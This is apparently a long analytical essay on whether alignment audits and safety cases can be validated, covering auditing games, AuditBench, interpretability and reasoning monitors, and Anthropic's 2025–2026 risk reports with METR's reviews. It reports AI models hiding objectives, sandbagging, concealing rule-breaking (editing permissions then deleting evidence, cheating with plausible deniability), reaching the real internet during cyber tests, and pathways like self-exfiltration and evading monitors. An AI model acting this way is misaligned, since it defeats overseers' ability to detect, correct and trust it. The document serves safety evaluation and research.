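The 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 19%, where the chance of finding at least three falls to 2.5%, to about 99%, where the chance of finding at most three falls to 2.5%. A clean assessment would lower a 5% prior probability of misalignment to 4.1% if d is at the bottom of that range and to 0.03% if d is at the top.

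Even four successes in four attempts would be compatible with a detection rate as low as 40%. By the rule of three, investigators would have to find the flaw in about 60 models in a row to be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in twenty.

The teams would also have to examine some ordinary models without knowing which ones those were. Otherwise, a team could get a perfect detection rate by calling every model misaligned, even if it couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

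### What the exercises have found

The practice goes back to *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to have a hidden objective and gave it to four teams. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. Anthropic says that the model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and that this is the only one of its major exercises in which it worked extensively to make the flaw hard to discover.

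All four teams looked for the same flaw. The exercise is good evidence that skilled people with enough access could find that particular objective, and it suggests that access matters a lot. Because it tested only one flaw, it can't show what share of other flaws the teams would have found.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) covered many more flaws. They trained versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as undue deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents describing it or on conversations demonstrating it. They also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

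The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. After a fixed amount of questioning, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each suspect model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat access, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool used another AI model to write a wide variety of texts for the suspect model to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%.

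A developer's own assessment might do much better, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and had a small budget. But unlike a real auditor, the agent had confirmation that there was something to find, and it could be wrong nine times without penalty.

Extra information did not always help the agent. With chat access alone, it identified deference to users in 17 of 64 runs and a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64. When it could also read the results of audits by Petri, the automated tool described earlier, it identified deference in 41 runs but the animal welfare behaviour in only 37. Sheshadri and colleagues report that agents sometimes neglected a useful tool, failed to separate its signal from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. A tool that works well in isolation may therefore add little to an actual audit.

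In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and another team could not reliably tell these from the ordinary models. Further training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score after training was not proof of sandbagging.

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes the company's own exercises, which tested parts of the auditing process it uses on real models.

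| Models under investigation | Investigators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a subtle flaw | People | They found the flaw and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with instructions to show one of ten odd behaviours | An automated audit | It found 7 of 10 |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 from realistic but faulty training | An automated audit, then a brief manual review | Both found problems in all four |
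| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that tried to undermine Anthropic, and two harmless ones | A person working with an automated agent | They caught all three and cleared the other two |
| A model that put flaws into code under particular conditions | Anthropic's alignment audit | It missed the model |

Anthropic writes that auditing succeeded in every exercise before the latest one, which is true only if finding seven of ten behaviours counts as a success. The audit missed the other three, including a passive form of sandbagging on research that is easy to mistake for a lack of ability and that Anthropic considers relevant to the risks in its report.

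The exercise with the three saboteurs also depended heavily on a person. The human auditor was more than 97% sure that these models were trying to sabotage the company, and put the chance below 50% for the two harmless models. But Anthropic reports that the automated agent alone found only one of the three saboteurs, although nobody had explicitly trained them to conceal their sabotage. The exercise also included too few models to estimate error rates precisely. Catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a detection rate as low as 29%, and raising no false alarms on the two harmless models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%.

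In the most recent exercise, the audit missed a flaw that Anthropic had chosen to be difficult to find, even though Anthropic had not trained the model to avoid mentioning it in other situations. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that audits are weaker against context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic points out that its monitoring of models in use does detect the harmful behaviour, and that its training checks flagged the data that produced it. It also argues that such a model would currently do no harm inside the company, because the conditions that trigger the behaviour don't occur there, but it accepts that a new tool could create them.

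By August 2026, Anthropic was relying only modestly on its experience with deliberately misaligned models. In its second Risk Report, it concludes from its work with "adversarially-designed training processes" that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". It draws a firmer conclusion, "unlikely", from its alignment assessment.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training, so the detection rate from these exercises may not apply to real cases. Researchers usually plant a flaw through brief training on a narrow subject, which can leave traces that ordinary training would not. They also have to confirm that the flaw is present, so they tend to choose behaviour that shows up reliably once someone knows where to look. But they may also hide the flaw carefully, while a natural one may be as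 obvious as the cheating and overselling that users already notice.

AuditBench provides direct evidence that the way a model acquires a flaw affects how often tests detect it. For the models that learned their behaviour from documents, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of runs, depending on how the researchers had trained them not to confess. The four groups of models are equal in size, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% for the models that learned the same hidden behaviours from demonstrations. With a detection rate of 85%, a clean result would cut a 5% prior probability of misalignment to about 0.8%, but with a rate of 31% it would cut it to about 3.5%. Nobody knows whether natural misalignment is more like the behaviour learned from documents or the behaviour learned from demonstrations, or whether it resembles either.

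Researchers can partly answer the objection by planting many kinds of flaw in many ways. If an auditing method finds nearly all of them, its success is less likely to depend on a quirk of how the models were made. This was part of the reason for AuditBench's design, and researchers can use its uneven results to see where current tools fail. Even a varied collection may not include anything like the real problem.

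Another reply is to produce misalignment through training that resembles a developer's own. Anthropic made the four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 in its exercise with realistic variants of its production training. The automated audit rated each of them less aligned than a comparison model, and the brief manual review found deceptive behaviour serious enough to start a major investigation. This is probably the best evidence that auditing works on flaws nobody designed in detail. However, a developer assessing a new model has no better-aligned version to compare it with. The manual review is more convincing because it did not depend on the comparison. It also found some concerning behaviour in the comparison models, though, which Anthropic attributes to how it had trained them.

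Realistic training does not always produce such obvious signs. "Hacker Opus", a model produced by training in Anthropic's worst training environments, looked no worse than ordinary Opus on tests that did not involve hacking or grading.

Anthropic also reports that small changes to its production training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. Such misalignment may therefore be less likely to arise by accident, which is a reason to lower the prior probability of it. This does not raise the detection rate, and it makes that rate harder to measure because researchers have fewer natural examples of subtle misalignment to test their methods on. Anthropic adds that Mythos Preview is much more capable than the Sonnet 4 models in the study, which significantly limits Anthropic's confidence that the findings carry over.

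Developers learn more from these exercises when an audit fails. If investigators miss a planted flaw that could plausibly occur in real use, the developer has found a gap in its assessment, even if natural flaws don't usually look like that. Success is harder to interpret because the most concerning misalignment is the kind that ordinary tests don't reveal, and the only examples of it that researchers can check are the ones they made themselves.

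### Evidence from a model's internal workings

Mowshowitz warns in *Claude Mythos* that it is dangerous to treat a model that looks aligned as one that is aligned. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, might help tell the two apart. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to a concept, such as concealment, and check whether those patterns are active while the model works. They can also strengthen or weaken a pattern and see how the model's behaviour changes, or use another AI system to describe the activations in words.

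These techniques helped Anthropic interpret some of Mythos Preview's odd behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of the model that gave itself permission to edit a file, then removed the evidence and called this harmless tidying. Patterns associated with strategic manipulation and concealment were active at the time, and a tool that translates activations into words labelled the action a "cleanup to avoid detection". In another case, the model came across the answer to a numerical problem in a database it was not supposed to read. It then gave a range around the answer that was narrow, but not enough to look suspicious. The translation tool's output again suggested that the model was cheating while trying to keep plausible deniability.

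From the outside, both cases might have looked like carelessness. The internal evidence makes deliberate concealment more likely, which matters a lot when deciding how to respond. Anthropic did not find a hidden goal from this evidence, and was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its user's task by unacceptable means.

Anthropic also used interpretability to check its behavioural tests. It weakened the patterns in Mythos Preview associated with recognising a test, then ran the tests again. The model cooperated modestly more with harmful instructions and misuse, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is some evidence against the possibility that the model behaves well only because it suspects a test. But Anthropic has no direct evidence that the technique would reveal a model that did so, and did not use it in its most realistic test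 environments.

AuditBench is one of the few attempts to measure whether evidence from a model's internals helps an investigator agent find a flaw. Where the models had learned the flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confession, tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Where they had learned it from demonstrations, the tools left the rate at about 34%. One tool, meant to make models more honest, reduced the agent's success over all 56 models from 35.5% to 22.3%. The most successful tools needed no access to the models' internals. These results come from one small investigator agent and a handful of techniques, so they don't show that interpretability can't work, but the interpretability techniques tested are far from reliable detectors.

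Certifying that a model has no dangerous goal would be harder still. Researchers have no complete list of what a model represents, so they can look only for patterns they have learned to recognise. If a pattern labelled "deception" is inactive, the model may be honest, or it may represent this deception differently. The labels are also interpretations. When Mythos Preview emptied files that it had no tool to delete, a pattern labelled as guilt and shame became active, but researchers cannot tell from the label alone what the model knew or intended.

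If a model computes a harmful plan only under rare conditions, its activations during an ordinary test will contain no sign of the plan. Researchers might find traces of it in the weights, but they would have to know what such traces look like. Anthropic was somewhat reassured by interpretability work on its recent models, but described the amount of that work as limited.

### Evidence from written reasoning

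Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they act, which is much easier to read than their activations. OpenAI calls a model more "monitorable" if people or AI monitors can reliably detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

Written reasoning is most useful when a task is too hard for a model to complete without it, so a model planning complex sabotage might have to write down parts of the plan. To avoid detection, it would need either to reason without writing or to keep the secret out of what it writes. Anthropic tests these abilities separately. In SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, success with long written reasoning rose from roughly 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos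 Preview. When researchers told Mythos Preview to try only where it was confident, it attempted only one of the tasks and succeeded at it about 35% of the time.

Mythos Preview and other recent models also failed to keep a password secret over long conversations with an AI investigator. Anthropic argues that a coherently misaligned model this bad at keeping secrets would probably reveal its misalignment during an alignment assessment. The argument is reasonable, but the password was in the model's instructions, which may have made it harder to hide than a goal learned in training. A misaligned model might also fail such tests on purpose. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, partly because it saw no reasoning about doing so, but that assumes the reasoning would have revealed the intent.

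Anthropic tested a monitor that read only a model's reasoning. The monitor flagged 96% of stealthy conversations from SHADE-Arena and 72% of single pieces of reasoning that another model wrote while playing a misaligned character. In some of the cases it missed, the character considered a harmful action and then rejected it. The monitor also flagged 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic, which would mean 12,000 flags in a million conversations.

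These rates apply only if the reasoning is informative, and training can make it less informative. If developers reward a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write something reassuring without behaving any better. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward signal in 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The problem came up again in the August Risk Report, and Mowshowitz describes reasoning as exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot".

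A model's written reasoning can also be misleading. In one of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, a Claude model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the model was on the real internet, and actions consistent with the model knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but still took offensive actions. A monitor that took the stated belief at face value would have classed the original attack as a misunderstanding.

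OpenAI has reported that written reasoning became less informative with GPT-6 Astra. This is a problem for any assurance that depends on written reasoning, because a monitor that worked well on an earlier model may have less information to work with on the next one. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI also warns that the grounds for trusting one generation may not be enough for a more capable successor. Apollo Research's conclusions about whether subversive reasoning can be detected at OpenAI could therefore go out of date quickly.

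### What a validated method would need

To be validated, an auditing method would need known error rates. Developers would have to report misses and false alarms for each main kind of misalignment, because a single overall figure could hide a gap like AuditBench's, between roughly 85% and 31%. They would have to test enough models to keep the uncertainty reasonably small. They would also have to keep the procedure the same, because a rate measured with one set of tools, one group of people and a week's work does not apply to a 24-hour review by someone else.

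The people who plant the flaws should not also design the audit, because they could tune it to the flaws they expect. Sheshadri and colleagues sensibly developed their tools on 12 of their 56 models, but the fairest test of those tools is on flaws that played no part in their development. Investigators should also be given some unmodified models and have to report "no flaw found" when that is their conclusion.

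Outsiders would then have to repeat the result. This is already possible for some research models. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, agent and training data, and Anthropic has released an open-source replication of the model from its original auditing game. It is much harder for frontier models, because their developers control access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the company's argument, but it relies solely on the internal report, and the reviewers call it relatively lightweight. A review like this can find weak reasoning but can't confirm a detection rate. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

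The arrangements at OpenAI come closer. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will have model checkpoints, training data and computing power for its own tests, while the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training. Neither has an agreed procedure to reproduce. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI says no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations.

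Independent audits of the same model would also allow an estimate of the detection rate that doesn't depend on planted flaws. Suppose one team finds 10 natural faults and another finds 8, with 4 faults on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 40% of faults and that the model has about 20 in total. Software engineers use the same reasoning to estimate how many bugs remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too optimistic if some faults are hard for everyone to find, and the method is little use for detecting a single well-hidden goal. It could still provide a check on the detection rate for more ordinary misconduct.

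The hardest requirement to meet is evidence that the results carry over to new models. OpenAI says a central research question is how well its measurements generalise to unfamiliar situations. Developers could test this by planting flaws in each new generation of models, publishing the detection rate they expect before the audit begins, and comparing it with the result. A method whose predictions held up over several generations, including a large jump in ability, would deserve much more confidence than one with a good record on Claude Sonnet 4 alone. The work would take time and computing power just when a company wanted to release its model, and the predictions could still fail if the way models reason changed suddenly.

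## Safety cases for misalignment risk

No developer has an auditing method with known error rates, but developers still have to decide which models to use and release. A safety case is a structured argument that sets out the reasoning behind such a decision so that others can challenge it. Google DeepMind promises to review safety cases before some launches. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft. The British Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for safety, tied to a particular use of the system and the setting in which people will operate it.

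A safety case has a claim, evidence, an argument that connects the two, and conditions of use. For example, a company might claim that its coding model will not cause a catastrophe by tampering with safety research. Its evidence is a set of tests in which the model was told to hide sabotage from reviewers and nearly always failed. The argument is that reviewers would therefore catch any sabotage by the model before it did serious damage. The conditions are that people review all the model's code and that the company does not train it further. If the company stops the reviews, the case no longer holds, even though the test results have not changed.

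### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible safety arguments into four types, only some of which require a finding about the model's alignment.

| Argument | What the developer has to show | Does it need a finding about alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | No |
| Control | The measures around the model would stop it if it tried | No |
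| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but would not | Yes |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe | Yes, about the advisers |

The inability argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve. A developer using it also needs some assurance that the model did its best in the tests, though this is a much smaller claim than that the model has no dangerous goals.

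In a control argument, the developer assumes the worst about the model's intentions and asks whether the safeguards would still hold. The attackers used to test the safeguards have to be at least as capable as the model, or the safeguards will look stronger than they are. The trustworthiness argument is the one that needs a test of alignment, and no accepted test exists. The deference argument is meant for a later stage, when people can no longer follow the evidence themselves and have to rely on AI advisers. The advisers could build a track record on questions that people can check, but people would need them most where checking is impossible.

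The five claims in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework fit the first three types of argument. Lack of autonomous capability is an inability argument, system oversight and architecture are control arguments, and the two kinds of alignment are trustworthiness arguments. Anthropic has published whole safety cases for particular models, and these cases combine all three types.

### Anthropic's cases from October 2025 to April 2026

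The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for obligations that might arise later under Anthropic's policy. It assessed the models that the company had deployed by the summer of 2025, chiefly Claude Opus 4, and concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

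Anthropic published two reviews alongside the pilot report, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR (2025) received unredacted copies of the report and the draft internal review, and Anthropic answered its questions in writing and in interviews with key employees. Anthropic (2025) published the report at the end of October, but focused on the situation up to August 20. Its later edits clarified the description of that period and did not introduce new safeguards.

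Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, set out its case in numbered claims. It began with prior expectations based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and researchers' difficulty in producing subtly misaligned models. It then argued that the alignment assessment had found no dangerous coherent goals. The third claim was that Opus 4.6 could not undermine that assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. This is an inability argument in support of a trustworthiness argument, since it holds that the model wasn't capable enough to fake being trustworthy. Anthropic used the same claims in the sabotage section of its February Risk Report.

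METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, one dated February 11 and a revision it received on March 3. It expected Anthropic to change the public version to resemble the revision. The full review also draws on METR's own evidence, including its measurement of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete and early results from unreleased tests.

The April report on Claude Mythos Preview rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic considered actions that would greatly raise the chance of a later disaster, for example by increasing the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50% in proportional terms, such as from 2% to 3%. The report covered harm that was only a side effect of a misaligned action, but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also left out harm through external use because few customers had access to the model. The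 safety case therefore depended on limited access, and a general release would have required a new one.

Part of the argument in April worked by elimination. Anthropic listed ways a model could become misaligned and asked whether each would leave signs. If training rewarded bad behaviour directly, or rewarded milder misbehaviour that then spread, Anthropic would expect to find traces in the training environments or data. It had checked those environments and fixed numerous problems, but it had missed some and had not measured how effective the checks were. Bad habits left over from pre-training, or produced by unbalanced data, would be harder to detect, but Anthropic expected them to be less severe because it saw no reason for them to be strategic or consistent.

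The remaining possibility was deceptive alignment, where a model reasons undetectably towards a bad end and deliberately produces harmless-looking data. By definition, no check of the data would reveal it. To rule it out, Anthropic had to rely on evidence that the model was bad at concealment, such as the secret-keeping tests described earlier.

Anthropic used these tests to support low estimates of both the chance that the model would attempt harm and the chance that an attempt would succeed. It reasoned that a model bad at hiding would have revealed its goals, and that monitoring would catch an attempt. The two estimates were therefore not independent. If the tests underestimated the model's ability to hide, both would be too low.

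In this report, Anthropic disclosed errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Three days after publication, it corrected a passage to make clear that adversarial testers had examined one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it.

A post on the Redwood Research blog questions how much the alignment assessment of Mythos Preview contributed. Anthropic had concluded that the model had no unknown propensities that would increase the risk, reasoning that the assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment. The post says that this reliability needs support. But it also says that current assessments are not critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If that is right, Anthropic's rating could be correct even if its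 main evidence is weak.

### The argument of August 2026

Anthropic made the structure much more explicit in its August Risk Report. The report describes the situation on July 15, 2026, and its misalignment section focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2. It defines misalignment as a property of a computation inside a model, and a misaligned computation can be present even when the output looks fine. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution.

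Anthropic considers eight pathways from such computations to catastrophe. A model could hold back broadly on safety research or undermine particular projects. It could help a later misaligned model by planting weaknesses in code or corrupting training data. It could copy itself out of the company or keep an unauthorised copy running inside it. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

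The report then divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists. The unknown kind is either pervasive, occurring over such a broad range of inputs that it should show up in training or testing, or context-dependent, occurring so narrowly that developers might miss it. For each kind, the risk is a product of three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented

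Adding the three products gives the total for the eight pathways. Anthropic estimates the factors in words, and it supports them with numbered claims.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
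| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Claim 4 covers probability and harm together, as low | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

The other claims cover matters outside this calculation. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways adequately describe the threat, and Claim 8 is that the risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low.

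Claim 2 rests on the misconduct Anthropic has seen in its models. The models break rules to get a task done, but the company has seen no sign of aims beyond the task or of covert misalignment. When it published the report, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions during UK AISI's cyber tests.

Claim 3 combines four lines of evidence: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the training process for these particular models, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic treats each alone as showing at most that misalignment is "unlikely", but concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". This is reasonable if the four can fail separately. Suppose each is three times as likely to look reassuring with a sound model as with a misaligned one. Together they cut the odds of misalignment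 by a factor of 3⁴ = 81 if they are independent, but only by a factor of three if one cause would make all four misleading at once. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment are clearly connected, since a model good at concealment could produce both a clean history and a clean assessment.

Mowshowitz accepts Claim 3 by Anthropic's definitions but finds some of the arguments for it weak. He thinks developers tend to manage what they know they will measure, so training may have improved the assessment results more than the model. Anthropic's report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, in which Claude raised a related concern. The review is an early example of an AI adviser commenting on a safety case about AI. It isn't a deference argument, because none of the eight claims depends on it.

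The support for Claim 4 is similar but weaker, because tests are more likely to miss a narrow fault. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to complete one of the eight pathways, and that current models are not capable enough. Mowshowitz questions the division between context-dependent and pervasive misalignment. A model that misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or only when it has a lot to gain, would count as context-dependent but could be just as dangerous as a pervasively misaligned one.

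Anthropic claims that monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. For most threats inside the company, it reasons that a model would need to make many attempts, many of them would fall within view of monitoring, monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then act in time. If monitoring caught 20% of attempts and the model needed ten, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If monitoring caught 5% of attempts and the model needed only two, the chance would be about 10%. The claim therefore depends on models being unable to do much with a few careful actions. Mowshowitz also doubts that a serious attempt would stand out from the milder misconduct that Anthropic already finds and tolerates.

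Anthropic treats some threats separately, and argues that a model deliberately underperforming on research is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and likely to be discovered. Mowshowitz agrees about conscious underperformance over time, but not about a model that simply lacks motivation, which he thinks already happens to some extent. Anthropic also expects to prevent catastrophic harm from the irreversible threats, in which a model copies itself outside the company or runs inside it without authorisation. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's argument that it could limit the damage once a model had escaped.

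Claim 6, the least confident, is that Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz disagrees even with that, because such misalignment would already have got past the company's checks. The report also does not claim that the harm would be small. The safety case for the most worrying kind of misalignment therefore depends almost entirely on the probability in Claim 3.

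### How the total depends on Claim 1

Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. To illustrate how large the effect could be with invented figures, we can count a full catastrophe as 10,000 units of harm and multiply the three factors in the order of the formula.

| Kind of misalignment | If Claim 1 is true | If Claim 1 is false |
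|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 10 × 10% = 1 | 100% × 10 × 50% = 5 |
| Unknown and pervasive | 1% × 1,000 × 40% = 4 | 5% × 1,000 × 90% = 45 |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 20% × 50 × 10% = 1 | 40% × 50 × 50% = 10 |
| Total | 6 | 60 |

By Bayes' rule, if the prior probability of pervasive misalignment is 5%, a clean result from an assessment that catches 80% of pervasively misaligned models lowers it to about 1%. If the model can undermine the assessment, the probability stays at 5%. The share of harm that Anthropic fails to prevent also rises, because the model can use the same skill to defeat monitoring. The middle figure is the same in both columns, although a model that is good at concealment would probably do more damage too.

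Since Claim 1 says only that strong covert capabilities are "unlikely", the overall estimate has to allow for both columns. If the probability that Claim 1 is true is c, the expected total is:

6c + 60(1 − c)

Total expected harm is 8.7 at 95% confidence in Claim 1 and 16.8 at 80%. When confidence is below about 91%, more than half of the expected harm comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false. At 80% confidence, halving the harm from all known misalignment would reduce the total by only 0.9. With these figures, better evidence about concealment matters far more to catastrophic risk than better everyday behaviour.

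Claim 1 is about ability, which helps Anthropic. The company's evidence is that the models do badly in tests of reasoning without writing it out, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise these tests. Business Standard reports that Anthropic considers it possible for a model to underperform to be deployed or to face less monitoring. It also quotes the company's concern that models may understand how they are overseen better than researchers believe.

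This isn't quite circular, because a model that consistently faked weakness would already need much of the ability it was hiding. A model with only a little of that ability would probably slip up somewhere. So if covert ability grows gradually from one model to the next, developers have a good chance of detecting it early. If it grows suddenly, they may not, and Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the report's limitations. The tests of Claim 1 are probably most reliable when a new model is only a small step beyond one the company already understands well.

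### What METR accepted and disputed

METR has tended to agree with Anthropic's ratings but dispute how the company reached them. Mowshowitz summed up METR's response to the August report in the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". Jurkovic and colleagues began their lightweight review of the misalignment section before Anthropic announced fuller access for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

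METR had much more information for reviewing the section about automated research, including extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, which Anthropic said they had not. METR had written that the equivalent section in February did not adequately support its conclusion.

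Outsiders with their own evidence reached similar ratings, which is reassuring. But in a safety case, the argument matters as much as the rating. If METR's belief that the risk is low rests on its own tests or on months of uneventful public use, it has not confirmed that Anthropic's reasoning works. A more capable model will have no such public record before its release, so its developer will need an argument that is sound by itself.

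### Objections to these cases

In an essay for MIRI about the frameworks of 2025, Collman and colleagues accuse developers of unreasonable confidence. Much of the charge also applies to the risk reports, because Anthropic rates risk in words without figures. The words are easy to confuse. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the system card for Mythos 5, which had described the alignment risk as "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body. Less than two months later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August report. Readers could not tell from either document whether "low" meant twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times the risk.

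The lack of figures also makes it hard to check whether the separate risks add up to the stated total. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low" but maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". However, Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low", and the overall risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. Mowshowitz, who noticed this, was inclined to call the overall risk "medium", though he added that nobody has strictly defined these terms.

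Nobody can measure the probability of a hidden goal precisely, so Anthropic could reasonably object that figures would suggest more precision than it has. But a range such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000" would show the uncertainty and let other people check whether the parts add up. Anthropic deserves some credit for guarding against overconfidence, because it lists ways its case could be wrong and raised the rating because of its own uncertainty.

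*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases from the standpoint of safety engineering. In industries that have long used safety cases, engineers usually start from the hazards of the whole system, including its operators and maintenance, and develop the case while they can still change the design. Anthropic starts from a model that already exists and argues that a chosen list of disasters is unlikely. Mowshowitz similarly argues, about Claim 7, that Anthropic prepared for the eight pathways on its list, so its ability to deal with them is a poor guide to how it would deal with an unexpected one.

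His main example is the problems at OpenAI that led up to the attack on Hugging Face. He describes mostly incidental harm, including damage to the training process, with no plan to sabotage safety research. Anthropic's definitions do include unintended harm from misaligned actions, so the objection is partly about emphasis. But they exclude honest mistakes, which someone responsible for the safety of the whole system would have to include.

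A safety case can also go wrong when its writers already believe its conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for decades. A careful safety case could have found the fault, but the failure suggests that someone should have the job of trying to prove the system unsafe, as Anthropic's internal stress-testing team and METR do to some extent.

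AI developers also treat a lack of warning signs as evidence of safety. Several of Anthropic's claims depend on its not having seen the signs it would expect from a dangerously misaligned model. This reasoning is legitimate if Anthropic would probably have noticed such signs, but the 2026 cybersecurity incidents are a reason to doubt that. Claude models gained access to real outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection, and Anthropic discovered the first three incidents only when it searched about 141,000 old transcripts.

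That search was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company later found more transcripts of runs with internet access while gathering material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The incident went unnoticed for about seven months, so Anthropic did not know about it when it published its case for that model in February.

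The incidents do not show a hidden goal. Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models were still trying to solve their assigned exercises. Breaking into systems is the assigned task in a cybersecurity test, so a real intrusion is harder to distinguish from normal work there than elsewhere. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

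This makes the record considerably better evidence than it was in February. But four known incidents are too few to estimate precisely how often the search would catch others, and Anthropic knew what those four looked like. A search for signs of internet access would also provide little evidence about whether a model was quietly doing poor safety research. A search that finds nothing should count for more when the developer has measured how often that particular search detects what it is meant to find.

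### Safety cases before training continues

Anthropic's safety cases mostly cover models already in use. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. This would address a gap, since a model can do damage during training or testing, before anyone decides whether to release it.

A safety case would be harder to write if it had to cover both the current version of the model and everything the model might become before the next review. An inability argument could be out of date within weeks. A trustworthiness argument would need an alignment assessment of a model that further training is about to change.

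Anthropic's experience with Model 2 shows some of the practical difficulty. Before using the model widely inside the company, Anthropic formally reviewed it and ran a limited trial in places with better controls. According to Mowshowitz, the review was much shorter than the one for a public release, consisted mostly of discussions among key people, and relied mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

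A control argument seems the most practical kind to make during a training run. The developer could test whether the training environment is properly isolated and whether the run can be stopped quickly, without first determining the model's goals. It would have to repeat those tests as the model became more capable, and decide in advance which results would make it stop the run. Otherwise, with an expensive run already under way, the developer would face strong pressure to find an argument for continuing.

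## Whether a standard needs a test of alignment

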